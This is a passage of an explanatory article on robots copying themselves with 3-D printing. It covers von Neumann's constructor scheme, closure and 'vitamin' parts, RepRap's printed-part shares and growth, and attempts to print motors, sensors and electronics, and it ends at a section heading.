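# Self-replication of robots through 3-D printing

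## What it means for a machine to copy itself

In robotics, self-replication means that a machine or group of machines makes a working copy of itself, which can then make further copies. 3-D printing, or additive manufacturing, makes an object by depositing or fusing material layer by layer from a digital design. Engineers use it for self-replication because a printer is an unusually general tool that can make a bracket, a pulley or a robot's forearm with only a change of design file. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of self-copying machines in the late 1940s, and inventors built simple mechanical replicators from ready-made pieces about ten years later. *RepRap*, by Jones, Haufe and colleagues, reports that in May 2008 a low-cost printer of the same name printed the plastic parts for a second printer, which people then assembled. At that time, no artificial machine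 had copied itself from raw materials without help.

Suppose a robot prints and assembles the parts of a second robot, and the second does the same for a third. For this to continue without people, the robots need a source for every part, including those that no printer can make. They have to fit the parts together and connect the wires. They also need a steady supply of plastic, metal and electricity. Each new robot needs control software adjusted to its own body, which will differ slightly from that of the robot that built it. Since printers jam and joints wear out, the robots have to test what they make and repair both the copies and the tools. If a person does any of these jobs, the number of robots can grow no faster than that person can work.

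Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, distinguish fabrication, which makes parts, from assembly, which rearranges them. A machine that receives all its parts from elsewhere only needs to assemble them. The book is the broadest survey of the field up to its date ("kinematic" means that the machines are physical devices rather than patterns in software). It is too old to establish what robots can do now, but its concepts have lasted. It lists 137 properties in which replicators can differ, so the word "replicator" alone leaves much about a machine unspecified.

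### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann started from a puzzle. A machine tool is ordinarily more complicated than anything it makes, and a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of its product plus rules for the building. So each generation ought to come out simpler than the last. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves. In his 1949 lecture *Re-evaluation of the Problems of Complicated Automata*, von Neumann described a machine that does the same. It floats in a container among an unlimited supply of elementary parts, perhaps a dozen kinds: rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, devices that weld or cut a joint, a few logic elements. It catches the parts that drift against it, identifies them and joins them together. It has four components:

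- A constructor, A, which builds any machine X from the surrounding parts when it receives a description of X.
- A copier, B, which duplicates any description without acting on it.
- A controller, C, which switches A and B on in the right order and releases the result.
- The description itself, written φ(X), a chain of parts that encodes the steps for building X, much as holes encode data on a punched tape.

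Now give the machine a description of A, B and C together. C starts B, which uses up the description and produces two copies of it. C then starts A, which consumes one of those copies while it builds a new A + B + C. Last, C attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and cuts both loose:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → (A + B + C) and (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The offspring can copy itself, but the parent cannot do so again because it has used up its own description. A population that worked this way would never have more than one member able to reproduce. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, pointed out that having B make three copies of the description would solve this. Von Neumann's slightly earlier *General and Logical Theory of Automata* avoids the difficulty because its constructor follows the description without destroying it.

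The description must serve both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. If A followed it and nothing copied it, the new machine would be complete except for a description, and so could not reproduce. The description cannot solve this by including itself, because it would then also have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann later quantified the problem in a model where machines occupy the squares of a grid. A machine that fills a rectangle of N squares needs a description at least 2N + 12 squares long, which cannot fit inside the machine. The copier avoids the problem by copying the description mark by mark without interpreting it, so a small copier with a fixed design can copy a description of any length.

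Von Neumann's machine works from a stored description of itself because he thought that a machine that tried to copy itself by inspecting its own body would probably fail. Probing a working machine sets off reactions that change it during the inspection, whereas a stored description stays the same. He compared the description to a gene. He also noted that if the description of any other device is added, the machine will build that device as well as its own copy. A self-copying factory could produce goods in this way.

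In a printing robot, the printer and arms are the constructor, the design files and assembly steps are the description, and an ordinary computer handles both copying and control. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) also names a 3-D printer as one possible constructor. Copying the files is trivial on modern hardware, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the constructor. Von Neumann's theory is little help there, because he assumed a free supply of finished parts and set fuel and energy aside. He admitted that by assuming the parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. The historical chapter *From Idea to Reality* observes that his design also has no means of maintaining itself, so damage from outside could easily stop it. He established that a self-copying machine is logically possible. Whether anyone can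 build one is an engineering question, and the answer depends heavily on which parts come ready-made.

### What the machine starts from

Von Neumann saw that choosing elementary parts that are too large and capable leaves nothing to explain about self-replication. Freitas and Merkle repeat a comic example from a 1980 NASA study of self-replicating lunar factories. A robot stands between two conveyor belts. One brings robots that are complete except for a fuse, and the other brings fuses. The robot plugs a fuse into each new arrival, which completes a working copy of itself.

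Most real claims fall into one of three levels, according to what the machine receives.

At the module level, a machine copies itself by joining finished standard units that already contain motors and electronics. Jones and colleagues describe a 2003 robot by Suthakorn and others that used three assembly stations to build a copy of itself from ready-made subsystems in 135 seconds. It could work this fast because the subsystems had already been made elsewhere. Modular robots, which rearrange or join identical units, mostly belong at this level too. Freitas and Merkle note that in most designs the group cannot manufacture its own units.

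At the level of printed and bought parts, the machine makes some components from feedstock (material a printer accepts, such as plastic filament) and someone buys the rest. RepRap is the standard example. Jones and colleagues call this "assisted" replication because people also do the assembly. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* rates RepRap as about a quarter of a self-replicating machine, since it makes half its parts and making parts is half the job. This is only a rule of thumb, but it helps guard against taking "self-replicating" too literally.

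At the raw-material level, the system starts from ore, sand, scrap or crops and does everything else itself. Deciding what counts as a raw material still takes some judgement. A sheet of copper-clad circuit board might count, or only the copper, glass and resin in it. Jones and colleagues rely on what a reasonable person would say.

A claim of self-replication therefore means little until its author names the level. Freitas and Merkle would accept all three as genuine, including the fuse robot. They argue that using pre-made parts is not "cheating", since people also depend on nutrients that their bodies cannot synthesise. This seems right as a point about definitions. But they also quote the roboticist Aristides Requicha, who asks where the components come from and suspects that the final act of copying may be trivial compared with making them. Requicha's question matters most to anyone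 who wants to know whether a robot population could grow without people, because robots that copy themselves by joining bought modules can multiply only as fast as a factory ships them.

An experiment in biology shows how much a replicator's inputs matter. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman put the genetic molecule of a virus, 4,500 units long, into a test tube and kept it supplied with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. Within seventy generations, according to Freitas and Merkle, strands of only 220 units had taken over. These strands copied themselves very quickly but could not have survived outside the test tube.

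### Closure and vitamins

Closure is the proportion of what is needed to make a copy that the system can supply itself. Freitas and Merkle apply the idea to matter, energy and information, so a lunar factory that made all its own bolts but took its commands from Earth would not have full closure. The items that a system cannot make and must get from outside are called its vitamins. The name comes from nutrition. People can reproduce but have to eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates can make. RepRap's *Category:Vitamin* page lists chips, motors, wiring, power supplies, steel rods, screws and grease.

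Full closure is possible in principle for a large enough system. The factories of the United States, taken together, can produce everything that goes into more factories, although they rely on human workers to do it. Closure is harder for a small system because making one missing part tends to require other parts that the system can't make. For example, a robot workshop needs a grinding machine to make its own ball bearings, and it would then also have to make the grinding machine's spindle, motor and bearings.

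Chips are the extreme case, since Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Shipping in a few ounces of electronics makes far more sense than copying several tons of equipment, so designers nearly always leave chips on the vitamin list. Early theoretical studies of manufacturing in space arrived at 90 to 96 percent materials closure in this way, with the remaining 4 to 10 percent sent from Earth.

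Percentages of this sort depend on what one counts. Here is an invented robot that prints its own frame, limbs and covers and buys everything else:

| Component | Number of parts | Mass | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed frame, limbs and covers | 120 | 17.0 kg | $400 |
| Motors | 12 | 1.8 kg | $2,400 |
| Chips, circuit boards and sensors | 28 | 0.4 kg | $2,800 |
| Wires, bearings and screws | 80 | 0.8 kg | $400 |
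| Whole robot | 240 | 20.0 kg | $6,000 |
| Closure (printed share) | 50% | 85% | about 7% |

The robot makes 85 percent of itself by mass and half by number of parts, but only about a fifteenth by cost, because its bought motors and chips are light and expensive. Mass matters for a rocket launch, while cost matters for building a thousand copies on Earth, which would require $5.6 million of bought parts. Closure by number also depends on which parts are counted, rising from 50 to 75 percent if wires, bearings and screws are left out. For RepRap, a real machine, Jones and colleagues give the printed share as 48 percent of parts without fasteners and 13 percent with them.

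These figures do not measure how close the robot is to independence. Without the 28 electronic parts, the other 212 do not move, and a system that makes 99 percent of itself stops copying when its stock of the last 1 percent runs out. Closure by function depends on which of the necessary jobs (holding, moving, sensing, computing) the system's own parts can do. It is harder to express as a number, but it is closer to what matters for a population on its own.

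### What printers can shape

Melted-plastic printing, or fused-filament fabrication, is one of the three families of printing process that matter most for robots. The printer pushes a plastic thread into a heated chamber and out through a nozzle about half a millimetre wide, which traces the part slice by slice. This process can make brackets, housings and coarse gears, and because the forces are low, the printer needs no heavy cast base. But ordinary plastics soften in heat and do not conduct electricity, and large parts can curl as they cool. Cheap printers also differ so much that one community design, RepRap's *RepRec Pick & Place Robots*, avoids any joint that depends on friction.

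Metal-powder printing spreads powder in a thin layer, melts the cross-section of the part with a laser or an electron beam, and repeats. It makes strong, dense metal parts, which can include internal channels that no drill could reach, but precise surfaces such as bearing seats usually need machining afterwards. Jones and colleagues rejected every laser process for RepRap, partly because of cost and partly because a printer was unlikely ever to print a laser. Ink printing extrudes a paste filled with silver, carbon, ceramic or rubber, which sets by drying, heat or light. It can lay down wiring, simple sensors and soft parts, but printed tracks generally conduct less well than solid copper wire, and many inks need an oven. No process in these families can make a modern processor, whose smallest features are thousands of times finer than a printer's nozzle.

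### Copying a program and copying a robot

An AI program consists of files: the numbers that training produced and the code that runs them. A computer copies the program by duplicating these files onto another existing computer. In von Neumann's terms, this requires only the copier. *From Idea to Reality* separates such "logical" self-reproduction from the physical kind, and Freitas and Merkle cite computer viruses as proof that artificial replicators can reach complete closure of information. A virus gets its matter and energy from machines that people built and plugged in, so it is not evidence of closure of matter or energy.

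A copy of the robot in the table, by contrast, takes 20 kilograms of material, the energy to shape it, many hours of printing and a box of bought motors and chips. Programs can multiply very quickly until they fill the available computers, but after that, more copies require more computers, which factories must make. An AI system that copied its own files to another server would show only that loading the control software, one step on the robot's list, is easy once a finished computer is available. It would not show whether robots can copy their bodies. The robot's computer could be smaller if the AI ran in a distant data centre and steered the robots by radio, but each robot would still need a receiver, motor controllers and sensors, all of which contain chips.

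## Printing the frame and mechanical parts

RepRap is the best-documented attempt to build a self-replicating 3-D printer. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began it in 2005, after the university acquired some commercial 3-D printers and it occurred to him that such versatile machines might be able to make their own parts. *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (Bowyer, 2006) described the goal as a von Neumann universal constructor, a general-purpose manufacturing machine that can also reproduce itself. But Bowyer never expected the machine to print all of itself, as he explains in TechRadar's interview *The 3D printers that print themselves*. It would print the fiddly shapes, and everything else would be cheap and easy to buy.

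He took this idea from biology. Almost every living species depends on others to survive and breed, so he saw no reason why a machine on Earth should manage alone. Jones and colleagues, including Bowyer, compare RepRap to red clover, which needs bees to reproduce and gives them nectar in return. Machines can make accurate parts continuously but are bad at assembly, which people do well. People would therefore assemble the printers and use them to make household goods (early ones included a coat hook and a pair of sandals). Because RepRap was never meant to produce a population that grows without people, it would be unfair to count the lack of one as a failed experiment.

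### How the machine works

Darwin, the first production design, is an open frame just over half a metre across. Steel rods form the edges, and printed brackets join them at the corners. Toothed belts move the print head horizontally, while threaded rods lower a fibreboard platform slightly after each layer. A motor on the head pushes the filament through an insulating tube into a brass heating chamber.

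For each slice of a part, software plots an outline and a zigzag filling. It also compares the slice with the one above, and the printer adds a temporary support under any area of the upper slice that has nothing beneath it. The machine draws about 60 watts and lays down 15 millilitres of plastic an hour, roughly a tablespoon.

### The first copied set of parts

A commercial printer made the plastic parts for the first Darwin in 2007. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009), the doctoral thesis behind Darwin's mechanical design, reports that a Darwin then printed a second set of parts in about 100 hours. Vik Olliver, a volunteer in New Zealand, assembled them with bought components in about 20 hours, and the whole machine cost about £300. On 29 May 2008 the new printer made its first part, a belt tensioner for itself, in about 20 minutes.

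To build the child printer, people bought the belts, nozzle and heating wire as well as RepRap's usual vitamins, such as motors and chips. They cleaned up small holes with a drill and peeled parts off the disposable base that stopped them warping. They also measured the results with callipers and set the adjusting screws until the child printed as accurately as its parent. A third generation would have needed the same purchases and manual work.

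### How much of itself a printer can make

RepRap's printed shares, 13 percent with fasteners and 48 percent without, come from Sells's count of Darwin's parts. Nuts, bolts and other fasteners made up 73 percent of the total, and other bought parts made up 14 percent. The 48 percent matches the "about 50/50" that Bowyer gives in interviews. Sells argues for leaving out the fasteners because a research machine needs bolts so that people can take it apart, whereas a finished product could be glued. That seems fair, but he also counts each motor and each complete circuit board as one part, which makes the printed share higher than if he had counted their components, such as chips and resistors, separately.

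The thesis also projects that the printed share could reach 94 percent in two steps. First, a redesign would replace most fasteners with glue, and the machine would print its own springs, toothed pulleys, bearings and platform. Sells expected this to take about a year and raise the share to 67 percent. Second, three new print heads, for hard resin, flexible polymer and metal alloy, would take about two more years and raise it to 94 percent. The remaining 6 percent would include the motors, electronic components, cable and heating wire. Sells accepted that 100 percent might be impossible.

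Later designers raised the share. *Realisation of Self-Replicating Production Resources Through Tight Coupling of Manufacturing Technologies* (Goudswaard, Hicks and colleagues, 2017) describes three student projects at the University of Bristol that started from RepRap designs with a share of 38 percent. The first two teams printed most or all of the frame and reached 54 and 50 percent. The third team's machine, Bertha, reached 73 percent with a milling tool that cuts the large frame pieces from fibreboard, so the printer only has to make the connectors. Goudswaard and colleagues point out that a second process lets a machine make more kinds of part but also makes the machine more complicated to copy.

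Another approach is to design the printer to need fewer bought parts. *Making a Self-Replicating 3D Printer*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, profiles Garth Minette, a web developer who created a printer named Snappy. *The most self replicating reprap yet* (2015), on the hobby engineering website Hackaday, describes it as built almost entirely from printed parts that snap together. According to the project's own page, RepRap's *Snappy 3*, the third version uses only one bearing and almost no screws, rods or belts, and costs about $216. The page lists it as 79 percent self-made, or 85 percent with cable chains.

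The second Snappy figure shows that the printed share of parts can rise without reducing the number of non-printed parts a printer needs. A cable chain is a string of small identical links that guides the wires. If each link counts as a part, adding forty printed links for every hundred other parts would raise the share from 79 to 85 percent, but the printer would still need the same motors and electronics.

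| Design | Self-made share by number of parts | Fasteners | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 13% | Counted | Built |
| Darwin | 48% | Left out | Built |
| Darwin, redesigned | 67% | Mostly replaced by glue | Projected |
| Darwin, with three more print heads | 94% | Mostly replaced by glue | Projected |
| Mendel (second RepRap) | 48% or 38% | Left out | Built |
| Mendel with plain bearings | 57% | Left out | Built |
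| Bertha | 73% | Left out | Built |
| Snappy 3 | 79% (85% with cable chains) | Almost none in the design | Built |

Mendel has two figures because Jones and colleagues give 48 percent and Goudswaard and colleagues give 38 percent, although both leave out fasteners. A ten-point gap between two designs may therefore reflect only who did the counting. A list of the parts people still have to buy is more useful, and for every machine in the table it includes the motors and electronics.

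### Where printed parts fall short

A printed part is weakest where one layer bonds to the next. Sells printed a working spring by running the layers along its length, so that bending it did not pull them apart. The same spring with its layers running crosswise would snap much more easily. A designer can choose the best layer direction for a simple bracket, but a robot's joint takes loads from several directions and will be weak in at least one. Layers of PLA, a plastic made from plant starch, bond to each other better than layers of ABS, the oil-based plastic that RepRap used before it.

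A machine made of strong parts can still flex at its joints. When the first Bristol team loaded its printed frame, the struts held their shape but the joints between them bent. The second team therefore tried to use fewer, stiffer joints. Bertha, which had a fibreboard frame of a different shape, was stiffer still. In one direction, it took 79 newtons to bend its frame by a millimetre, compared with 18 for Mendel's frame of steel rods and printed brackets.

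The largest object Darwin can print measures 200 by 150 by 100 mm, but the machine is 650 mm tall. Its long parts therefore have to be either bought rods or several printed pieces joined together, and the frame can bend at each extra joint.

Precision limits which moving parts a printer can make. Darwin and Mendel position the print head to about 0.1 mm, and the smallest features they had produced, the teeth of gears, were about 1.5 mm across. The teeth on Darwin's pulleys were slightly too fine to print, so people bought the pulleys. Olliver then replaced one of the belts with the kind of ball chain that holds a bath plug, which runs on a pulley coarse enough to print. Smooth sliding bars are harder to avoid buying because they need closer tolerances than the printer can hold.

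Rubbing surfaces also wear. Greased printed bearings worked in Darwin, but Mendel's designers switched to bought ball bearings to make the machine more robust. Some users put plain bearings back, which raised the self-made share from 48 to 57 percent and presumably made the machine less durable. Jones and colleagues had collected no reliability statistics, though in their experience a Mendel ran for several hundred hours before something went wrong. At Darwin's rate of 100 hours for a set of parts, that is enough time to print only a handful of sets between repairs. The printer can make some of its own spares, but a person has to fit them.

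Heat is a more basic obstacle, because the nozzle has to melt the same plastic that holds it in place. RepRap extrudes PLA at about 190 °C and ABS at about 240 °C. To protect the rest of the machine, the designers put a barrier of PTFE, a heat-resistant plastic, behind the hot chamber. The PTFE swelled under pressure and caused blockages, so later versions enclosed it in brass or replaced it with a fan-cooled steel tube. Builders have to buy all of these materials. A printer that only melts plastic cannot make its own nozzle, since any plastic it can melt would also melt in use. It would need a second material, such as the resin that Sells proposed, which stays hard once it has set.

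Printing is also slow. Darwin's plastic parts total about 1,200 millilitres. Printing them should take 60 to 80 hours at the machine's nominal speed, but the first copied set took about 100. Simpler designs and faster printers reduced the time. *D3D Thesis*, a set of design notes from the open-source machine group Open Source Ecology, gives 10 hours for the parts of the Prusa Mendel, a simplified version of Mendel, and 20 hours for those of its main rival.

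Longer prints have more chances to fail. The motor that feeds the plastic can stall, and the nozzle can tear away a strand it has just laid. One of the brackets in Sells's thesis has a ragged top because the printer ran out of plastic near the end. Darwin could not inspect the part it was making, so after a stall it kept printing in the air until a person noticed. The second Bristol team found that large parts were slow to print and prone to failure, so the third team decided to cut them from board instead. Bertha, however, could peel a finished part off its flexible bed and begin the next without human help.

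### Errors from one generation to the next

If people calibrate each new printer only by comparing it with its parent, small errors can add up. Suppose every printer makes its parts 0.2 percent larger than its parent's. After ten generations, a bracket that should be 100 mm long would measure 102 mm, and its holes would no longer line up with a bought steel rod. If the errors were random, with some generations too large and others too small, the typical drift would still grow, but more slowly, reaching about 0.6 mm. Checking each generation against an outside standard would hold the error at about 0.2 mm.

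Sells and his colleagues relied on a check of this kind. The shape of every part comes from a design file, which does not degrade, so only the scale of the parts and the squareness of the machine can drift. A person measures each part with callipers against its specification, then corrects any remaining error with the machine's adjusters. Jones and colleagues conclude that RepRap's copies do not get worse with each generation, though they acknowledge that the callipers, like the motors, come from outside. The argument is sound as long as someone has accurate callipers. The physical evidence was slight, consisting of one child printer and the one belt tensioner it made.

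Bought parts provide a second, less obvious standard. The teeth of a factory-made belt are evenly spaced, so a given number of motor steps moves the print head a known distance even if the brackets are slightly wrong. Sells suggests that a later machine might print its own V-belt, which has no teeth. The distance moved would then depend on the pulley's diameter. A printed pulley slightly too large would enlarge everything the machine made, including the next pulley. In this case, making a larger share of its own parts would worsen the machine's copying errors, and a robot population without human suppliers would need accurate gauges of its own.

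Goudswaard and colleagues mention another remedy, building from small standard blocks that lock into position. The shape of the blocks corrects the machine's inaccuracy, provided that something can make accurate blocks.

### From four machines to 4,500

At the start of 2008 there were four RepRaps. Jones and colleagues estimate that two and a half years later there were about 4,500 machines derived from them. That is just over ten doublings in 30 months, or one every three months. (Starting from a single machine would give twelve doublings, one every two and a half months, but four already existed.)

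This is a poor measure of how fast printers copied themselves, because the team started its estimate from sales of electronics kits, which no RepRap could make. The total also includes RepStraps, printers that can make parts for a RepRap but not many of their own, and the team could not tell how many of the 4,500 were RepStraps.

The timing is even stronger evidence. In January 2009 Sells estimated that there were over 1,000 Darwins in the world, a number he attributed largely to a company that sold kits. In the same thesis he wrote that geometric growth through replication had "yet to happen". Going from four machines to 1,000 takes eight doublings, so about eight of the ten doublings came before replication had contributed much. The first sale of a complete set of parts from one RepRap to people who wanted to build another was in November 2008, for a case of beer.

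An earlier draft of the paper by Jones and colleagues put the total at 2,500 in October 2009. If both estimates are roughly right, growth had slowed by then, with the doubling time lengthening to ten or eleven months. The printers could have been copied much faster, since 100 hours of printing and 20 of assembly is about a week's work. The three-month doubling time mainly reflects how quickly the hobby spread among people who could order the parts.

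### Why most owners do not copy their printers

In his 2006 address, Bowyer imagined a RepRap that makes one copy of itself and one plastic comb every day. After 18 days, its descendants would be making more combs than a moulding machine that produces 10,000 an hour, provided that people had room for them all. In a Hackaday article ten years later, an admirer of the project who had built RepRaps explained that this growth had not happened because hardly any owners print another printer.

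The reason was money and time. A set of printed parts for the Prusa Mendel cost around $120 when the design was new. Two years later it cost $40 to $60, and by 2016 imported sets sold for $10 to $20. At that price, it was not worth running and maintaining a printer for hours to make a set. The motors and electronics still cost a few hundred dollars, and factories could sell a complete machine for less than an individual would spend on making one. The article is based on the writer's acquaintances rather than a survey. Some readers replied that they had printed several printers, but one who had built about a dozen agreed that falling prices had made building them uneconomic.

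Printer designs also shifted toward factory-made parts. Jones and colleagues had expected the machines to improve through a kind of Darwinian selection, as users copied the better versions. The machines did improve, but users chose printers that were cheap, accurate and easy to set up, so designers used factory-made aluminium frames and precision slides. Nobody was selecting for printers that could make a high share of their own parts. Snappy shows that a higher share was possible, but it remained a specialist's project.

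Defenders of self-replication can answer that cost explains people's choices but is little evidence of what machines could do. An owner who buys a $15 set of parts has a printer that could have made them. Bowyer also believes that automation can reverse economies of scale. In Raspberry Pi's *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer*, he compares manufacturing to laundry, which moved from the home to the town laundry and returned once washing machines needed little attention.

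This reply is right about the printed parts. If robots did the printing and assembly, these would not take up the owner's time, and much of the Hackaday objection would disappear. The reply does not apply to the motors and electronics, which people bought because the printers could not make them. We can therefore learn little from RepRap's history about whether machines could copy their own frames if they had to. But it does suggest that as long as factories sell parts, buying them would often be cheaper than making them, even for an automated workshop.

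A company that prints parts for its own printers would be a better test than a hobbyist, because it has a commercial reason to do so. Prusa, whose founder Josef Prusa began as a RepRap contributor, may be an example. Darwin's Theories Blog (2026), written by a user of Prusa's machines, reports that the company manufactures them with a lot of printed parts. The blog gives no count of these parts, and it is unclear how much of each printer the company's own machines make. The same writer once ordered parts for a RepRap but could not get them all, found the assembly intimidating and gave up, then bought a ready-made Prusa printer years later.

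## Printing motors, wiring and electronics

The parts that RepRap's builders had to buy perform most of a robot's functions. Motors move the joints, batteries supply the current, and sensors measure the positions of the limbs. A computer calculates the robot's next action, and power electronics (switches that can carry large currents) control the current to each motor. These parts also account for most of the cost, as in the hypothetical 20-kilogram robot with the printed frame.

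Of these parts, researchers have come closest to printing a complete motor. An electric motor works through the interaction of two magnetic fields. Current in a coil produces one, and a permanent magnet usually produces the other. The coil wraps around a core of soft magnetic material, which concentrates the field while the current flows and loses nearly all its magnetism when the current stops. A printer that makes motors therefore has to handle a conductor, an insulator and two kinds of magnetic material, which is much harder than printing with a single plastic.

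### A linear motor from one printer

*Fully 3D-Printed Electric Motor Manufactured via Multi-Modal, Multi-Material Extrusion* (Cañada, Bigelow and Velásquez-García, 2026) describes a motor whose parts all came from one printer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is a linear motor, which moves back and forth instead of turning. An alternating current makes the coil and the magnet push and pull on each other against a printed spring, so the moving part vibrates.

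The team fitted a commercial printer with four extruders because the motor's five materials come in three forms. The rigid insulating plastic and the flexible plastic are filaments, the two magnetic materials are pellets, and the conductor is an ink. According to MIT News' *3D-printing platform rapidly produces complex electric machines*, the ink had to harden without much heat or ultraviolet light, since either can damage the insulating plastic. The extruders also had to line up closely, because even a slight misalignment between layers can spoil the motor.

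Printing the motor took about three hours and used about 50 cents of material, excluding labour and the printer. *Additive Manufacturing of Electrical Machines and Electronic Devices*, the doctoral thesis of lead researcher Cañada Pérez-Sala, puts the cost of the printer's parts at under $4,000. After printing, the team assembled the components and magnetised the permanent magnets, which have almost no magnetism when they leave the nozzle. The motor therefore took three steps to make, although MIT News describes a platform that could print electric machines in one.

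Removing the assembly step would be hard. According to 3D Printing Industry's *MIT's Multi-Material Extrusion Platform Develops Fully Electric Motors On-Site*, the researchers noted that moving parts have to come out separate from each other, overhanging parts need support, and layers of different materials have to stick together. A support material that dissolves afterwards might help with the first two problems.

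The coil produced a magnetic field of up to 2.03 millitesla, about forty times the Earth's, and the magnets produced up to 71 millitesla. The moving part travelled at most 0.318 millimetres, when driven at its resonant frequency of 41.6 cycles a second. At that frequency, each push adds to the motion left over from the last one, so the part moves farther than it would under a steady current of the same strength.

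Raising the voltage would add little travel. Electronic Design's *Multimaterial 3D Printer Creates Entire Electric Motor "On the Spot"* (2026) reports that the force rises in proportion to the steady voltage across the coil. But once the spring has bent far, the force needed to bend it grows with the cube of the distance. Doubling the voltage then doubles the force but increases travel by only about 26 percent (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26), and it quadruples the heat in the coil.

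MIT News also reports that the motor, which used 50 cents of material, performed as well as or better than similar motors made by more complicated methods. A third of a millimetre of movement might be enough to work a small valve, but an elbow has to turn through a right angle or more while carrying a load. Most robot joints need a rotary motor. In early 2026, a fully printed one was still a future aim for the MIT team, and the printer could not yet make the motors that drive its own print heads.

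### Rotary motors and the trouble with copper

Alex Ellery's group at Carleton University in Ottawa has built a rotary motor from mostly printed parts. Ellery, who works on self-replication, reasons that a printer, a lathe and a robot arm are all arrangements of motors under feedback control. A machine that could make motors would therefore be much closer to making other machines.

In *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025) report printing a motor's frame, shaft, bearings and bolts in ordinary PLA, and its rotor core in PLA filled with iron particles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee printed the magnets from neodymium-iron-boron powder in a plastic binder, and a brief, powerful current through a coil then magnetised them. The group made the motor's coils from copper foil, which a hobbyist's cutting machine can cut into ribbons. The group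 treats this cutting as a form of 3-D printing because one established 3-D printing process builds objects from cut sheets.

The Carleton and MIT teams each claim to have made the first fully printed motor of its kind. Carleton's claim depends on counting foil as printed, and an earlier paper weakens it. In *3D Printed Electric Motors as a Step Towards Self-Replicating Machines*, Elaskri and Ellery (2020) describe what appears to be the same rotor, with the same 17 turns of foil on each pole. That foil was bought copper tape, and they conclude that everything except the coils was printed. The brushes, which carry current to the spinning rotor, were pieces of ordinary copper wire.

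The motor ran at 700 revolutions a minute, much more slowly than a commercial motor of similar size, and Ellery and colleagues judge it "too inferior for practical utility". They blame the coils. A motor's torque is proportional to the current, the number of turns, the area of the coil and the strength of the magnetic field:

torque ∝ current × turns × area × field

The ribbons had to be 5 mm wide because narrower ones broke during winding. Only 17 turns fitted on each pole. One of the group's earlier rotors had 95 turns of ordinary wire. With everything else equal, 17 turns would give about 18 percent of the torque of 95 turns.

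A second experiment supports this explanation. The group took apart a commercial motor and built a copy with a printed rotor core, printed magnets, and ordinary wire of the same gauge and number of turns. The copy reached 54 percent of the original's speed. When they put the printed rotor inside the commercial motor's magnets, it ran faster than the original. So a printed core seems good enough, and printed magnets are weaker but usable. The magnets are weaker because binder takes up about a third of their volume. Oak Ridge's process gives about 0.5 tesla, while the dense magnets in high-performance motors typically exceed 1 tesla.

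A part printed in solid metal can still have poor magnetic properties. Elaskri and Ellery tested magnet poles made from a strong steel by a laser-based 3-D printer. At the same coil voltage, the field at the pole's surface was 3.1 gauss, compared with 41 gauss for a soft iron pole (10 gauss equal 1 millitesla).

The Carleton group concluded that no current conductive plastic could serve as a motor winding. It tested Electrifi, a copper-filled plastic filament that an ordinary printer can extrude. Electrifi's resistivity of 0.006 ohm-centimetres is about 3,500 times that of solid copper. At 3.4 volts, the printed coil carried 0.2 amperes and already had hot spots. If its resistance stayed at 17 ohms, the 12 volts that the motor needs would produce about 8.5 watts of heat, over twelve times as much, in a plastic that begins to soften below the boiling point of water.

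Conductive ink works better than copper-filled plastic. Ellery and colleagues cite an earlier electromagnet, printed whole with the plastic, that could carry only 60 milliamperes and produced about a twentieth of the field of the 2026 MIT coils. But the best inks contain metal particles that must be heated to fuse into a continuous track, and the heat can melt the plastic underneath. A finished track is also difficult to lift and wrap around a rotor.

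A robot workshop could instead wind its coils from wire. Factories make wire by pulling a metal rod through a series of ever smaller holes, and Ellery and colleagues suggest adding this process to a printer. They had already converted a small lathe into an automatic coil winder. The workshop could also use an industrial metal printer. 3D Printing Industry describes companies that print solid copper windings for high-efficiency motors. Either method would probably make a much better motor than foil does, but the workshop would then also have to copy a wire-drawing bench or a metal printer, with all its parts.

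Avoiding motors seems less promising. The Carleton group also made a rotor turn by heating three wires of a nickel-titanium alloy that shortens when warm. Each wire had to cool before it could pull again, which limited the rotor to about one turn a second.

### Sensors, batteries and power electronics

Simple sensors suit printing because many of them are conductors of a particular shape. For example, the resistance of a thin zigzag track on a flexible strip rises when the strip bends, so the track can measure the angle of a finger joint. Pressure sensors can use piezoelectric materials, which produce a voltage when squeezed. Ellery and colleagues describe one such sensor that other researchers printed from silicone rubber and ceramic particles, with electrodes of silver and carbon nanotubes.

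These sensors can detect when a robot touches something or measure how far a joint has bent. They cannot replace a camera, whose millions of light detectors sit on a silicon chip. Even a printed strain gauge needs a circuit to amplify its small signal and turn it into numbers. Many printed "interactive objects" in Elaskri and Ellery's survey of earlier work contain bought accelerometers or circuits inserted during or after printing. A printed quadcopter in the same survey had printed silver wiring but bought motors.

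Batteries are difficult to make more because of their chemistry than their shape. A printer can lay down the two electrodes as pastes, and researchers have made small working batteries this way. The battery also needs an electrolyte to carry charge between the electrodes and a case to keep out air and moisture. Lithium batteries require a supply of refined lithium compounds, which must stay very dry during manufacture. A workshop could instead use lead-acid batteries, which need much simpler materials but weigh about five times as much for the same energy. Robots that stay at a workbench can run from a cable.

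Power electronics are closer to computer chips in difficulty. To hold a robot's arm steady, a controller adjusts the current to each motor hundreds or thousands of times a second, usually with silicon transistors that switch on and off even faster. A brushed motor like the Carleton one makes this easier because its brushes reverse the current mechanically as the rotor turns, while brushless motors need electronics to do this. But brushes wear out, and the robot must still control the motor's speed.

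3-D printers can already make passive electrical components, such as resistors, which limit current, and capacitors, which store charge. *Semiconductor-free, monolithically 3D-printed logic gates and resettable fuses* (Cañada and Velásquez-García, 2024) describes this kind of printing as well developed. Active components, which use one electrical signal to control another, are much harder to print.

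### Logic from a heated trace

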